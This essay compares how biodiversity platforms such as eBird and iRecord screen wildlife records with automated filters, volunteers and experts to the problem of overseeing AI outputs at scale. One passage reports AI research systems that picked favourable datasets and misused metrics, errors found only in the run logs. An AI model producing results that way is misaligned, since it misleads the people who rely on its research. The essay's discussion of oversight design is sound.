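# Tiered Volunteer and Expert Review on Biodiversity Platforms as a Model for Overseeing AI Outputs

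## What problem do wildlife records and AI outputs share?

Biodiversity platforms are websites and apps where members of the public report the wild animals, plants and fungi they come across. Scientists use the reports to map where species live and how that changes, so someone has to decide which reports to believe, but there are far more reports than experts who could check them. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious work have a similar problem, because AI systems write faster than anyone can read. The platforms have spent a couple of decades working on their version of the problem with automated checks, volunteers and expert committees, so they are a plausible place to look for ideas about overseeing AI.

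Suppose a birdwatcher in Vermont reports a Red-headed Woodpecker at a garden feeder. The species is rare there, the birdwatcher took no photograph, and the bird has gone. *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* (Massa, 2025) describes how volunteers on eBird, the largest platform for bird records, handle such reports. Many beginners who report a Red-headed Woodpecker have actually seen the more common Red-bellied Woodpecker, so the volunteer checks whether the description mentions a red crown and a barred back, which would suggest a Red-bellied. The volunteer can also email the birdwatcher for more detail, and may know from past reports whether they are careful.

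The volunteer can use everything on file to judge how likely the claim is, but nobody can check it by looking at the bird again. (A claim is any statement that someone submits for checking. A record is a claim that a given species was at a given place on a given date.) A stranger could look at a photograph ten years later and disagree with the first decision, but if there isn't one, the argument can go on indefinitely. Sibley Guides' *Certainty in sight records*, on the disputed sightings of the Ivory-billed Woodpecker, calls the question of whether such observations are correct "simply a debate over percentages".

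Most bird records are in this position. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's media archive held more than 81 million photographs (All About Birds, 2025), while eBird holds over two billion observations. Even if every photograph belonged to a different observation, only about 4% of observations would have one. In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby, Anonymous and colleagues call the rest eyewitness accounts and cite extensive research finding that eyewitnesses are more confident than they are reliable.

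Platforms differ in how much evidence they ask for, and three of them come up repeatedly in the research on checking:

- eBird began in 2002 as somewhere for birdwatchers to store their records, as Down To Earth's *The remarkable rise of eBird* recounts, and the Cornell Lab runs it. It requires no physical evidence for most sightings.
- iNaturalist takes observations of any living thing, mostly as photographs, and other users suggest or confirm the identification. An observation needs a photograph or a sound recording to reach Research Grade, the site's label for one that has the required details and enough agreement on what it is.
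- iRecord, which the UK's Biological Records Centre runs, collects sightings of all kinds of British wildlife. Volunteer specialists, whom the site calls verifiers, check the records, and a photograph helps but is not compulsory.

### Which AI outputs are like the woodpecker?

Computer code mostly avoids this problem. If an AI system writes a function and a programmer has tests for it, a machine can rerun them in seconds, as often as anyone likes, and a failure shows that the function doesn't do what the test requires. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to test. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a 2025 study of AI-written code in which missing conditional checks, the lines that deal with unusual cases, caused over 90% of the weaknesses.

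Mathematics differs even more from the woodpecker case. Mo's example is a project in knot theory in which neural networks found patterns and human mathematicians proved the theorems those patterns suggested. The proofs established the theorems, so nobody needed to know how the networks had found the patterns.

A long analysis of whether a company should enter a new market is much closer to the woodpecker example, as is a summary of sixty documents. The summary's reader can judge whether it is coherent and fits what they already know, which is roughly what the volunteer does with the bird report. They probably won't read the sources, since the summary was meant to save them from doing so.

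Bird sightings, however, are often impossible to re-check, whereas re-checking AI outputs is more often just too expensive to do every time. Anyone with a few days to spare could go back to the sixty documents, but nobody can go back to the woodpecker at the feeder. Whoever oversees an AI system can therefore find out whether a small number of outputs are correct, while the people who run a bird platform usually can't do the same for a sighting without a photograph.

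How much work it takes to check an AI output depends partly on what records the system's operators keep. Mo describes an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two AI systems that carry out research and write it up as papers. The systems made errors, such as picking favourable datasets and misusing metrics, that a person could easily miss by reading only the finished paper. Finding them required the logs and code from the whole run. A saved log is a bit like a photograph of a bird, because it gives a second person more to examine than the first person's account.

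### Terms for the ways review can go wrong

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems when their outputs are too numerous or too difficult for people to check one by one. In a crude version, an office runs an automated check on its AI-written reports, and staff read every report it flags as odd, plus a random tenth of the rest.

A false acceptance is a wrong claim that review lets through. In an example from Massa, a birder reports an Eastern Wood-Pewee in late March, which is early for the species. The bird is actually a starling imitating a pewee. The reviewer, a volunteer who can accept a record or leave it unconfirmed, plays the birder's short audio clip, hears what sounds like a pewee, and approves the record.

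A false rejection occurs when a reviewer rejects a correct claim. In the matching example, the birder did see a pewee in March, but the only description they gave was "I know what I saw!", and the reviewer reasonably wanted more detail.

That second record is marked unconfirmed because the evidence was insufficient, not because the reviewer found that the birder was wrong. eBird removes an unconfirmed record from the public data but keeps it on the observer's own list, and the reviewer can reverse the decision if better documentation turns up. eBird also gives this status to the occasional record that a reviewer feels sure is a misidentification, so an outsider can't tell from the label alone which of the two happened.

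Given the same evidence, a stricter reviewer will make fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. According to All About Birds' *What should I do to report a rare bird?*, the general feeling in bird recording is that leaving out some genuine but poorly documented sightings is better than including some inaccurate ones. This suits a scientific archive, where one missing sighting does little harm, although an observer whose true record is rejected may feel slighted and stop contributing. The same preference may not be right for AI outputs. Someone checking an AI-written list of possible drug interactions would probably rather keep a doubtful entry than lose a real one.

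The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that are true, or wrong, before anyone examines a particular one. It affects the error rate among accepted records more than people tend to expect, even when the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that 20% of reports of Red-headed Woodpeckers at Vermont feeders are right, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of correct records and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 woodpecker reports, the reviewer accepts 180 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted records are false. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 reports of Northern Cardinals, of which 990 are right, they accept 891 correct reports and one wrong one, and only about 0.1% of the accepted records are false.

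eBird gives its users part of what they would need to estimate a base rate. The app marks each species by how often it appears on recent checklists from the area, with 6% or more counting as common. That measures how often people report the bird, though, and not how often they are right when they do.

An audit is a fresh check of a random sample of claims to measure the error rate. For example, an editor might pick 50 of last month's 5,000 AI-written summaries at random and compare each with its sources. The sample has to include accepted claims, because otherwise the audit would miss false acceptances. Audits are weaker for sightings without photographs. A second expert can reread the description and reach a different verdict, but this measures only how much experts agree, and two experts can agree on a wrong identification.

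### How much there is to check

eBird passed two billion observations in June 2025, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026), and 140,000 people used it for the first time that year. Kelling (2018), in *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, put the total at half a billion in March 2018, so it quadrupled in a little over seven years. At the time of the earlier count eBird had more than 1,300 volunteer reviewers, or one for roughly every 385,000 observations. To read all two billion at ten seconds each would take one person about 3,000 years of full-time work.

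People review only a small share of the records. A filter, an automated rule that compares each record with what is expected, lets the ordinary ones through and flags the unusual ones for a reviewer. Streby and colleagues cite a Cornell Lab figure that 94% of submissions are of the expected kind. If that share held for the whole database, the remaining 6% would still come to 120 million records.

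The clearest figures on AI outputs come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an article on the news site Infobae, reports on the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September. Over the three months to the end of September, the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

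Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and does not give the share of the code that goes into use without human edits, so we cannot conclude that each engineer has exactly 45 times as much to review. But an engineer who tried to read all the code would be reading far more than engineers wrote two years earlier.

Research is harder to check than code, which comes with tests, and AI systems are doing more research too. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little step-by-step direction, were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August. Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" means that the model can do most of a task from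 a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

Mo calls the distance between what science produces and what people can verify the "verification gap", and estimates that it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. The estimate is very rough. It assumes that the amount to check grows in proportion to the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, which has been doubling every four to seven months, while human checking capacity stays constant. But longer tasks do not always need proportionally more checking, and people can use AI to help them check. Even so, it seems hard to dispute that the gap will grow.

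### What recording schemes do about it

Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021) carried out the broadest survey of how wildlife recording schemes check their records, *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*. In late 2019 they searched the scientific literature for ecological projects that rely on volunteers and found 434 papers drawing on 259 schemes. They then looked for each scheme's checking method in the papers and on the scheme's website.

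The researchers found no information on how 117 of the schemes, or 45%, check their records. Some of these schemes may check carefully without documenting it, and others may trust their volunteers. The information was harder to find for older schemes, smaller schemes, and those that ask for no physical evidence. This last gap is unfortunate because data users most need to know who checked a record when it comes without evidence.

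That left 142 schemes:

| Method of checking | Schemes using it | Share of the 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 118 | 83% |
| Community consensus (agreement among participants) | 24 | 17% |
| Automation | 14 | 10% |

The numbers add up to more than 142 because some schemes used several methods. Every scheme that used automation also used another method on part of its data, most often expert review.

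The table may not represent how people check wildlife records in general, because it counts schemes rather than records. A platform with a billion records counts the same as a county newt survey, and automation probably handles a much larger share of records than of schemes. The searches are also seven years old.

Baker and colleagues give some good reasons for relying on expert review, chiefly that experts are accurate, though not flawless, and that a single wrong record of an invasive species can send a control team to the wrong place. They also suspect that many schemes never made a deliberate choice, because experts were the default when the schemes began and changing the method midway risks making old and new data hard to compare. Relying on experts causes delays and leaves gaps where no expert is available for a region or group of species. Baker's later doctoral thesis describes the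 bottlenecks that can arise as the volume of data grows.

Baker and colleagues propose a hierarchy of review. A scheme first gathers what it can about each record: how easily people confuse the species with another, whether the date and place make sense, and how accurate the observer has been before. Automation or community consensus then handles most records. Consensus suits records of well-known species with photographs, on platforms with many users. Automation needs past records for comparison but can work without photographs. Records that these methods cannot settle with enough certainty go to an expert, a step known as escalation. Each scheme decides how much certainty its intended uses require. Baker and colleagues expect the escalated records to include species that are new to the scheme, rare, invasive, or outside their usual range or habitat.

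The experts also help write the automated rules, which have to change as surprising records accumulate. Otherwise a scheme could keep rejecting true reports of a species that is moving north.

Baker and colleagues recommend this hierarchy but did not test it on a set of records by comparing its errors with those of experts working alone. They say that schemes may need research into the risks of switching, and they suggest running the old and new methods side by side for a while. The design is still appealing, and Mo proposes a quite similar one for AI-generated research, also without a test. Both designs save expert time on the assumption that an ordinary-looking claim is probably right. If a beginner mistakenly reports a common bird in a place where it is common, the filter will not flag the record, and no expert will see it unless somebody audits the accepted records.

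## How does a filter decide which claims a person sees?

An eBird filter is a table with a row for each species and a column for each part of the year. Each entry is the highest count of that species that a person can report on one checklist (the list of birds recorded on one outing) without setting off a flag. When a birdwatcher submits a checklist, the software looks up the limit for each species in that area on that date and flags any count above it.

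eBird uses Lubbock County, Texas, as the example on its help page. The limit there for the Chihuahuan Raven is 10 all year, so a report of 10 ravens goes straight into the public data and a report of 11 goes to a reviewer. The Horned Lark's limit changes with the season and is 50 in June. The Common Raven has a zero all year, so the software flags every report of one, however good the photograph. The Barn Swallow has a zero only from November to February.

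One number per species and date is therefore enough to flag a species that is rare in the region, a species that is out of season, or a count that is too high. The filter checks only the species, count, place and date, so a careful description makes no difference until a reviewer opens the record.

The filter also affects what people report, because it generates the list of species that the app offers them. Massa explains that a birdwatcher who sees something unexpected has to search for it beyond the default list and add a comment before submitting. eBird asks people at this point to look again or recount, but not to lower a count just because the software flagged it. Streby and colleagues cite a Cornell Lab source who said that some users lower their counts anyway instead of adding details, because reviewers have "trained" them in what ought to be there.

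A prompt can be useful even without a reviewer. Project FeederWatch, in which people count the birds at their feeders, bases its limits on counts from earlier participants in the area. FeederWatch's *Confirming rare birds and high counts* describes a message prompting the participant to check whether they really meant 100 waxwings or only 10. If the count is right, the participant confirms it with one click and usually has nothing more to do. A report of a rare species needs a photograph or a description.

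### Who sets the limits, and how well

On eBird, volunteer editors with local knowledge set the filter limits, and in some regions they update them every week. An editor can set a low limit for a regular species that people often misidentify, or for one that lives at only one or two sites, so that more reports of it reach a reviewer. Massa adds that editors sometimes tighten a filter for a few days during events that attract beginners, such as the Great Backyard Bird Count, with species like the Red-headed Woodpecker in mind.

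eBird Commentary's *Lubbock County, Texas, USA* (2024), written by a former eBird reviewer who has birded in the county, argues that several of the Lubbock filter's limits are far too loose. The worst is the limit for the Cackling Goose, which breeds in the Arctic and which many birdwatchers struggle to tell apart from its relative, the Canada Goose. Even one would be extraordinary in Lubbock in mid-July, but the former reviewer opened a checklist and found that the app would accept ten without asking for details. July checklists that reported the species there averaged between two and four birds, apparently more than anywhere else in the world outside the Arctic breeding range. The equivalent figure for Sedgwick County, Kansas, also on the plains, was zero. The most likely explanation is that people in Lubbock have been misidentifying Canada Geese for years and the filter has let the records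 through.

The Horned Lark limits fail differently because they are too high. The highest count ever recorded in the county exceeds the limit in only one week of the year, so the filter flags almost nothing. The critic would prefer that editors set limits between the usual maximum and the occasional very high count. The critic attributes the loose limits to laziness or a lack of free time, and admits that the version on the help page may be out of date, although the goose test was run live.

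Limits can also be too tight, usually because one filter covers too varied an area. Wallace's *Data Guys* profiles Rob Bielawski, a volunteer who edits Virginia's filters. Dark-eyed Juncos breed high in the Blue Ridge Mountains but are rare in summer across about 99% of the area their filter covers, so the filter flags every correct report from the ridge. When Bielawski started in 2015, the state had about 20 regional filters, and he set out to split them by county and city. He would also like limits that depend on elevation, but concedes the filters will "probably never be perfect".

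When an editor changes a filter, eBird runs the new one over every record already submitted from the region. A birdwatcher may get an email about a sighting from years ago that nobody questioned at the time. This often happens when an editor replaces a broad regional filter with local ones. Rechecking old records seems sensible, since some mistakes only stand out after enough data has built up, but few people keep notes on a sighting that looked routine.

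Streby and colleagues argue that changing the limits can also distort the historical record. Suppose a species has lived in a county for years, but reviewers rejected reports of it. Once an editor raises the limit, new reports pass automatically but the old ones stay out, so the species seems from the data to have arrived that year. Conversely, if an editor lowers a limit to zero because a species has left, correct old records drop out of the public data until a reviewer accepts them again. It is unclear how often either happens.

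### Record Cleaner and automatic acceptance

British schemes use a different set of rules, called Record Cleaner. National recording schemes wrote the rules for their own groups of species, and iRecord applies them to incoming records. According to the National Biodiversity Network (NBN), the rules highlight records outside a species' known range or season, and records of species that are inherently difficult to identify.

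The Biological Records Centre's *Record Cleaner Rule File Descriptions* explains that identification difficulty is the only type of rule every scheme has to supply. On eBird, difficulty matters only if an editor chooses to lower a limit because of it. Record Cleaner can flag a report of a hard-to-identify beetle even if the place and month are normal, so it catches some mistakes that a filter based on place and date would miss. The difficulty rating is crude, though, because it is the same for a species whether the observer saw an adult or a larva. A rule for a species also does not apply to its subspecies or named forms, so the harlequin ladybird's rule does not cover a record entered under the name of one of its colour forms.

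A Record Cleaner flag has less effect than an eBird flag. The recorder gets a message but doesn't have to act on it, and the verifier sees the result next to the record and can sort by it. NBN describes the checks as a decision-support tool and stresses that a highlighted record is not necessarily wrong. In most iRecord schemes a person also decides on the records that pass, so the rules help organise the work but don't reduce the number of records to review.

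The Biological Records Centre's *Feedback from verification workshop* (2019) reports that a few schemes go further and use the rules to mark uncontroversial records "considered correct" without a person making a decision. BirdTrack, a British recording site for birdwatchers, does the same with records that pass all its checks. Workshop participants discussed whether more schemes should do this, because records were arriving faster than the existing verifiers could deal with them.

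The UK's Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers count birds along fixed routes, uses automatic acceptance but also has a person look at every record. *BBS Online* (2025), a manual from the British Trust for Ornithology, describes how the software compares each count with thresholds for location, number and date. A Swift on 1 April would fail on date, and 11 Treecreepers in one 200-metre section, probably a 1 typed twice, would fail on number. Records that fail get the status "Requires checking". Those that pass get "Assumed correct", and most keep that status permanently and count towards the national population trends.

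A regional organiser then reads through each visit and can query any record, including ones the software passed. The status "assumed correct" is separate from the two statuses for records that a person has accepted, one with evidence and one without, so an analyst could in principle treat machine-passed records differently. That distinction seems worth preserving.

The organiser's review may not be very demanding, however. Organisers approve about 80% of visits as a whole, and the approve button also accepts any outstanding flags. BTO admits that its thresholds cover large regions and lag behind changes in where birds live. Fulmars on an east-coast cliff keep triggering flags because they are rare in the region as a whole, and so do Ring-necked Parakeets in parts of England where they are spreading. An organiser who has dismissed the same false flag many times might well start to accept other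 flags without checking them, although BTO gives no figures on this.

### How many records get a flag

*Emergent Filters*, a 2011 conference paper by Steve Kelling of the Cornell Lab, Yu and colleagues, reports that birdwatchers submitted almost 18 million observations to eBird in 2010. The filters flagged 720,000 of them, or 4%. Reviewers marked 10,800 of those as invalid, which is 1.5% of the flagged observations and 0.06% of all observations.

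The 0.06% leaves out any mistakes among the 17.28 million observations that the filters passed, so it is not eBird's error rate. If, for illustration, 1% of those were wrong, they would contain 172,800 errors, 16 times as many as the reviewers marked. Reviewers also wrongly accept some records and wrongly reject others, so the 1.5% is not a true error rate even for the flagged records. Wiggins, Lagoze and colleagues say in their 2014 workshop paper, *A Sensor Network Approach to Managing Data Quality in Citizen Science*, that eBird has no ground truth to compare its records with.

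The figures for later years look very different. They come from the same 2014 paper and from *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality* (Kelling, Fink and colleagues, 2015).

| Year | Observations submitted | Flagged | Share flagged | Share of flagged records marked invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | almost 18 million | 720,000 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 2013 | over 44 million | almost 2.4 million | 5% | just under half |
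| 2014 | not stated | over 3.5 million | about 5% | about half |

It is hard to believe that the share of flagged records marked invalid rose about thirtyfold in three years. Perhaps reviewers changed what they counted as invalid, or many of the 2010 records were still waiting for a decision. The 2011 paper may also contain an error. If the 1.5% was a share of all observations, then reviewers marked about 270,000 as invalid, which is 38% of the flagged ones and much closer to the later figures. Kelling reported in 2018 that reviewers validated 57% of the records they evaluated, which leaves 43% that they did not. Nothing in the 2011 paper confirms this error, but the 10,800 figure probably shouldn't carry much weight.

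The share of records that get flagged has been much steadier. The newest figure appears to be the one mentioned earlier from the Cornell Lab, about 6%. eBird's help page gives no rate.

Even when a filter flags a steady share of records, reviewers have more work as the total grows. The number of flagged records roughly quintupled between 2010 and 2014. By Kelling's count, reviewers had spent more than 190,000 hours on almost 23 million observations by 2018, or about 30 seconds each. At that pace, reviewing the records flagged in 2014 alone would take about 29,000 hours.

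### Can the data set the limits?

By 2011 the Cornell Lab thought its reviewers were overworked. The *Emergent Filters* paper tested whether eBird could calculate its filter limits from past records instead of having volunteers set them, and whether it could skip the review of unusual records from skilled birders.

The test used data from Jefferson County in New York State, at the eastern end of Lake Ontario. Birdwatchers had submitted more than 6,000 checklists from the county, containing over 73,000 observations. A regional expert had already written a filter for the area, which the researchers could use for comparison.

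For each species and date, the researchers first calculated the share of checklists that included the species, pooling the seven days centred on that date across the years 2003 to 2011. Some dates had only three checklists, so pooling reduced the effect of chance. They then gave each date the highest share found within three days on either side. For example, if the share for Chipping Sparrow were 4% on 23 April and 9% on 26 April, 23 April would get 9%. This lengthens each season slightly, so a report of a bird that arrives a couple of days early is less likely to be flagged.

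The filter treated a record as an outlier if the species fell below a 5% threshold on that date. The paper describes the threshold as "5% of total frequency", which could mean 5% of all checklists or 5% of the species' own peak. Under the first reading, the filter would flag every record of a scarce bird that never appears on 5% of checklists.

The calculated filter flagged more than 3,000 observations, while the expert's filter flagged 750. The expert had set looser limits for every species the researchers examined. For instance, the expert's filter allowed Swamp Sparrows and Savannah Sparrows in any month, although nobody had reported either species to eBird from the county before mid-April.

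Some of the difference between the two filters came from the expert's knowledge of the bird. Chipping Sparrows stop singing at the end of July and moult into duller plumage, so people report fewer of them even though the birds are still around. The expert's filter allowed for this, but the calculated one was based only on reports. Lowering the threshold to 2% or 3% would have produced fewer flags but let more misidentifications through.

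To deal with the extra flags, the researchers added a statistical model of the observers. Ecologists already used models that separately estimate whether a species is present at a site and whether a visitor will detect it. The standard version assumes that nobody reports a bird that isn't there. The new version drops this assumption and sorts observers into high and low expertise. Each group has its own probability of reporting a species when it is present and another for when it is absent.

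Nobody observes expertise directly, so the model estimates it from a person's eBird history: how many checklists they have submitted, how many species they have reported, and how many of their records reviewers have rejected. To train the model, eBird staff labelled 100 birders as experts and 208 as novices, based partly on the birders' reputations. The model used five easy species, such as the Blue Jay and the American Robin, and five difficult ones, such as the Willow Flycatcher and the Veery. The researchers then applied it to 36 birders from Jefferson County whom they had kept out of the training data. It rated the expertise of 10 as high and 26 as low.

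In the combined system, the calculated filter picked out unusual records, the software accepted those from high-expertise observers, and the rest went to review. This system flagged about as many records for review as the expert's filter did, so it saved no work, but it seems to have directed reviewers to subtler problems. For example, American Tree Sparrows arrive for the winter at about the time that Chipping Sparrows leave, and beginners confuse the two because they look similar and both visit feeders. Low-expertise observers reported Tree Sparrows earlier in the autumn than high-expertise observers did, and the expert's filter would have passed these early reports as normal.

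There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers established only that the newly flagged records were suspicious, not that they were wrong. The model also gave low ratings to several people their peers knew to be very good birders, because it partly measures how much someone uses eBird. It also learned from staff opinions and past rejections, so it may be predicting whom eBird already trusts. The researchers warned against accepting everything from one class of user, and pointed out that an expert at home may be much less expert elsewhere.

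A second trial gave better numbers. In 2012, researchers applied the two-step filter to past records from Tompkins County, New York, which has far more data. The filter cut the reviewers' workload by up to 43% and identified 52% more potentially invalid records, though, as before, the flagged records were not necessarily invalid.

*eBird* (Kelling, Lagoze and colleagues, 2013) describes a revised version of the filter that sets the threshold at 10% of each species' peak frequency on checklists. A bird that appears on 68% of checklists at its most common gets a threshold of 6.8%, and one that peaks at 6.5% gets 0.65%, which is fairer to scarce species. The filter flagged 7% of observations in Tompkins County (50,743 of 704,053) and 8% in Jefferson County. About three-quarters of the Tompkins flags came from people the model rated as experts, which makes sense because experts look for rare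 birds. Accepting those records automatically would leave about 12,000 to review.

The local reviewers checked the experts' outliers for more than a dozen confusing species and upheld over 95% of them. That is reassuring, but the reviewers also confirmed who counted as an expert, so they presumably knew whose records they were judging. If 5% of all the experts' flagged records in Tompkins County were bad, automatic acceptance would let in about 1,900 bad records without review.

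It is unclear how much of this eBird adopted. The 2013 article describes the calculated filter as already in place across the United States. Only months earlier, Wiggins, Gerbracht and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Crowdsourcing Citizen Science Data Quality with a Human-Computer Learning Network* that eBird relied on limits set by experts, and according to the current help page, volunteers still create the filters. The calculations may well inform the volunteers' choices, but people still seem to make the final decision about the limits.

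### Mistakes that look ordinary

A filter misses the beginner's mistaken report of a common bird, described earlier, because it measures how surprising a claim is, not whether it is true. Whether it catches a mistake can therefore depend on the date. If a beginner in Jefferson County reports a Tree Sparrow as a Chipping Sparrow in January, the calculated filter will flag the record, but it will pass the same mistake in a week when it allows both species.

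Streby and colleagues tested eBird's screening by submitting invented sightings from across the United States under 196 fictitious user accounts. All 19,295 records that fitted the filters entered the database. Another 93 fell just outside the limits and went to reviewers, and 27 of those were also accepted.

The experiment confirms that an ordinary-looking record gets essentially no scrutiny when it arrives. The researchers call the result near-total confirmation bias and conclude that eBird's data are beyond repair. That conclusion goes much further than the test allows, because real birdwatchers are mostly trying to get it right and the experiment cannot show how often they fail. In the office with the AI-written reports, ordinary-looking reports would also go unchecked, except for the random tenth that its staff read anyway.

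The gap can also widen by itself. Volunteers set limits partly from past data, and a calculated filter uses only past data. If enough people in Lubbock report Cackling Geese in July, those reports become part of the record of what is normal there, and the next one looks more plausible than it should.

eBird has two ways of catching such mistakes later. One is the re-run of changed filters. If an editor in Lubbock set the July limit for Cackling Geese to zero, every July goose in the database would go into the review queue. But somebody has to notice the problem first.

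Users can also send records to review. Volunteer editors and anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can report a photograph or sound recording labelled with the wrong species. They click a report button, choose "Wrong Species" and suggest the right identification in a comment. The record then goes to the local reviewer, just as if the filter had flagged it. Some reviewers also search for mislabelled media themselves. *Culling Seagull Records*, a talk one of them gave at SeaGL in 2024, describes how a few reviewers use their own open-source scripts to help with the work.

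The 100-checklist rule is an easy way to test commitment, and it brings in many more people than there are official reviewers. It also helps catch errors that no filter would question, such as a photograph of a Canada Goose labeled as another plausible species. But a user has to come across the photograph and recognize the mistake, and most eBird records have no photograph or recording to report.

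## How does a reviewer judge a claim that cannot be re-checked?

When eBird's filter flags a report of a Red-headed Woodpecker at a Vermont feeder, the record joins the local reviewer's queue. The queue lists the newest records first by default, but reviewers can work in any order, and some review all reports of one species together. The reviewer reads the observer's notes, looks at any photographs or recordings, and decides whether the evidence is enough to accept the record.

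Marie Hosch reviews eBird records for northeast Florida. In 10,000 Birds' *An interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird reviewer*, she says most reports take seconds and need no follow-up, usually because the observer has attached a photograph or recording. A strange call can take much longer, because she may ask other birders what they think or phone her co-reviewer.

Without a photograph, a reviewer relies mostly on the observer's notes. According to eBird's *Comments*, many observers write things like "best view ever!" or "seen by six observers", which don't tell the reviewer what the bird looked like. eBird's *How to document your sightings* recommends describing at least three independent features that identify the species and explaining how the observer ruled out similar ones. In its example, an observer reports a Glossy Ibis outside its usual range and describes a tall, dark, glossy bird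 with a long down-curved bill and pale lines on its face. That description also fits a White-faced Ibis, so it could be accurate and the record still wrong. For a surprisingly high count of a familiar species, Phainopepla Fables' *Elements of a Bird Description* (2013) advises observers to explain how they counted, which is more useful than describing the bird.

Reviewers want more evidence for rarer birds. eBird expects more for the first record of a species than for a common bird out of season, and sometimes accepts only a clear photograph or recording. Johnson (2015), in *advice for eBirders*, quotes Kimball Garrett, a Los Angeles reviewer, who calls the requirement "something of a sliding scale". Garrett needs little or no documentation for 20 Soras, a kind of marsh bird, at Piute Ponds. The filter flags that count only because it would be very unusual away from a few known sites.

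If the notes aren't enough, the reviewer can email the observer, usually starting from a template. Massa explains that if there is no reply within 14 days, the record becomes unconfirmed unless the reviewer tries again. An observer who realises the bird was a Red-bellied Woodpecker can change the record, which sends it back to the queue. The reviewer can't change it for them.

eBird's emails asking for more documentation can upset people. Will (2026), in *Not a sighting, eBird email request for more documentation being misinterpreted*, mentions two new eBird users who complained about them within a week. eBird recommends that reviewers write to everyone whose record needs more detail but doesn't seem to require it. In the test by Streby and colleagues, reviewers accepted some of the invented out-of-range sightings without asking the supposed observers anything. In a comment on the preprint,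 Alexander Lin-Moore replies that eBird kept out most of the fakes, as it should have. But some of the fakes that weren't accepted may still have been waiting in the queue, so it is hard to say how many a reviewer doubted.

### What happens to the record

eBird hides the woodpecker report from its public maps until the reviewer accepts it, though the other birds on the checklist stay public. Once accepted, the report appears on the maps and in the data that scientists download. Massa notes that rare-bird alerts go out before review, so other birdwatchers may already be on their way to the feeder.

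An unconfirmed record stays out of the public data, so a scientist using the data can't tell whether reviewers rejected a report of the woodpecker, haven't reviewed it yet, or never received one.

eBird can also hide everything a person submits. Its community guidelines allow this for people who invent sightings, and for those who submit many dubious records or consistently ignore reviewers. They can still use eBird for their own lists.

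### Why iRecord has six categories

iRecord originally gave verifiers three options: Verified, Queried and Rejected. "Verified" could mean that the verifier had identified a beetle from a sharp photograph, or only that they trusted the person who reported it. Harvey, van Breda and Roy, in *iRecord’s review of verification terms*, explain that many verifiers wanted more options and that other recording systems already had them. After a consultation that drew 70 responses, iRecord adopted a two-level scale. These are the definitions in iRecord's *Verification and record checks*, slightly shortened:

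| Broad decision | Finer category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct | The verifier can confirm the identification, usually from a photograph or specimen. |
| Accepted | Considered correct | The verifier has seen no photograph or specimen but is highly confident, given the difficulty of the species, the date, the place and the recorder's skill. |
| Unconfirmed | Plausible | The species, date and place make sense, but the evidence can't rule out a misidentification. |
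| Unconfirmed | Not reviewed | Nobody has looked at the record, or nobody has reached a decision. |
| Not accepted | Unable to verify | The verifier is highly confident that the record is probably wrong but has no photograph or specimen, or the photograph doesn't show enough, or the details are too vague. |
| Not accepted | Incorrect | The verifier can confirm a mistake from a photograph, a specimen or information from the recorder. |

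Verifiers can still use only the broad decisions. On iRecord, "unconfirmed" covers records that are plausible or still awaiting review, while on eBird it means that a reviewer or the 14-day limit has kept the record out of the public data.

When a recording scheme sends its data straight from iRecord to the NBN's public database, only accepted records go through. Schemes that download the data for their own use can choose whether to keep plausible records.

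Separating "Incorrect" from "Unable to verify" lets reviewers learn from rejected records. Suppose a scheme rejects 100 moth records, 10 because the photograph shows a different moth and 90 because there is no usable evidence. The 10 show which species people confuse, and may still be useful once an iRecord verifier corrects the name. The 90 may include many correct identifications. Someone who counted all 100 as mistakes could badly overestimate how often recorders misidentify moths, and the same problem affects eBird's figures for "invalid" records.

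Distinguishing wrong records from unverifiable ones also helps the people who submitted them. Someone whose photograph shows a different moth from the one they named needs to know how to tell the two species apart, while someone who sent no photograph may only need to take one next time. An editor checking an AI-written summary could usefully make the same distinction between claims that the sources contradict and claims that the editor can't find in them.

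iRecord's own definitions blur this distinction, though. "Unable to verify" covers records that the verifier thinks are probably wrong as well as those with a hopelessly blurred photograph. Two separate categories would have been clearer.

### Bayes' rule

Reviewers who ask for more evidence of a rarer bird are roughly following Bayes' rule, which starts from the base rate and determines how much a piece of evidence should change the probability that a claim is true.

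Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 birds of a certain appearance belongs to a rare species and the other 999 belong to a common lookalike. Observers who see the rare species name it correctly 95% of the time. Observers who see the common one mistake it for the rare one 1% of the time. If somebody reports the rare species and gives no other information, Bayes' rule says:

P(rare | report) = P(report | rare) × P(rare) ÷ [P(report | rare) × P(rare) + P(report | common) × P(common)]

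= (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999)

≈ 0.087, or about 9%

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 birds belong to a rare species. Observers correctly report 95 of them, but also report 999 of the 99,900 common birds as the rare species. Only 95 of these 1,094 reports are right, so more than nine in ten are wrong even though the observers are very good at identifying birds.

Odds make it simpler to add more evidence. The odds that a bird is the rare species start at 1 to 999. A report of the rare species is 95 times more likely if the bird is rare (95%) than if it is common (1%), so the report changes the odds to 95 to 999. Suppose the observer's notes also describe a bill shape that 60% of people who saw the rare species would mention, but only 0.3% of those who mistook the common one for it. Those notes are 200 times more likely if the report is true. Multiplying the odds by 200 gives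 19,000 to 999, or about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

The description of the ibis fits both species, so it barely changes the odds. "Best view ever!" probably doesn't change them much either, since people also get excited about birds they have misidentified.

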